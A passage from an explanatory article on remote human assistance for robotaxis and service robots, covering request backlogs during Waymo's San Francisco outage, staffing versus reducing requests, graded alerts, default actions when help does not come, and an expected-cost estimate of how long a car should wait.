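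Rare hazards cause a different problem, because most alarms are then false. If each check takes 30 seconds, a supervisor of the kitchen robots would spend 53 minutes on false alarms for each real hazard. Supervisors can also stop paying attention, as the operator in Tempe did. A remote employee who only answers requests has less chance to become inattentive between them, but relies entirely on the detector and won't be asked about a failure it misses.

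Supervisors also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven self-driving companies, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote employee gave the car wrong information. All seven companies had told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often remote staff help their cars, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether a company has enough staff.

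### Fewer requests or more people

Waymo now alerts managers when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Managers can also mark a whole area as having no power. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes the company's product director as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This raises the threshold for requests when one event would otherwise trigger hundreds of them. Waymo has also trained hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

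Applying different remedies to the illustrative fleet of 800 cars and 20 employees gives a rough comparison.

| Change | Cars standing still | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | |
| 40 employees instead of 20 | About 45 | On a normal day they are busy only a sixth of the time |
| Cars know about the outage and ask at one dark light in eight | About 10 | Someone has to recognise the outage and mark its area correctly |
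| Cars act alone after waiting 30 seconds | About 60 | Almost half of the requests get no human check |

Doubling the staff barely works here. They would be busy 95% of the time during the outage, so a slightly larger fleet or slower answers would bring the queue back. Reducing the requests is cheaper and more effective, provided that the cars can cross dark junctions safely without help. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but an employee had approved an unknown number of them.

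A robot can also check whether anyone is free before it starts a job that needs help. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) compares rules for assigning deliveries to robots that need people to load, receive or clean them. Under a rule designed to minimise late deliveries, the robots made most of their calls for help when the staff who move patients and goods were all busy. Calls waited 6.3 minutes on average, and the robots spent 36 minutes a day waiting for people. Adding a check for a free worker halved the number of calls, cut the waiting to 15.5 minutes a day and improved the service, but the robots then saved the staff 6.5 minutes of work a day instead of 11.9.

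### Graded alerts

Ranking requests by urgency shortens the wait for the worst cases, though not the queue itself. If 20 of the 400 stopped cars are blocking an ambulance or a bus, the employees in the example could answer those 20 in half a minute instead of nine and a half minutes. But the ranking has to be right, and a car may not detect that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it.

Evidence that people respond better to graded alerts is limited. *See Something, Say Something* (2026) tested a mobile robot that adjusts its warnings to how serious a nearby hazard is. It gave fewer unnecessary alarms than a version with fixed priorities, and 78% of participants preferred it. But participants only watched the robot and did not have to act on its warnings, so the result mainly shows their preferences rather than how they would respond. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*,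 people made poor use of an automatic aid even though it gave an estimate of its certainty with each yes-or-no judgment. Designers should therefore test whether a graded alert changes decisions before relying on it to reduce the workload.

### When nobody answers

A car that asks for help needs a default action if no answer comes. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. On 20 December Waymo's cars apparently still had a connection, but they were in a queue for help, and some waited in the junction. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the jams show why the term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that qualifies as highly automated should keep moving safely or reach such a condition while it waits for help.

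The expected-cost rule can indicate how long an answer is worth waiting for. Suppose crossing a dark junction without confirmation causes a crash once in 100,000 times, confirmation would prevent half of these crashes, and a crash does as much harm as 600,000 minutes of delay to one vehicle. Confirmation is then worth

1/100,000 × 0.5 × 600,000 = 3 minutes of delay.

If the stopped car holds up ten others, it causes those 3 minutes of total delay in 18 seconds. If the expected wait is longer than that, the car should not request confirmation, because waiting 18 seconds and then going anyway would add the delay without removing the risk. If an ambulance is behind it, even a few seconds may be too long. If the crash risk were one in 1,000, an answer would justify a 30-minute wait, and the car should look for somewhere to pull over first. These inputs are invented, but a company could estimate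 the real ones from records of its cars' crossings.

A default also covers events that nobody has prepared a special message for. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November the company paused its San Francisco service when cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In both cases one event stopped many cars at once, though neither jam is known to have involved a backlog of requests. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to rehearse those plans with the city before the next earthquake or blackout.
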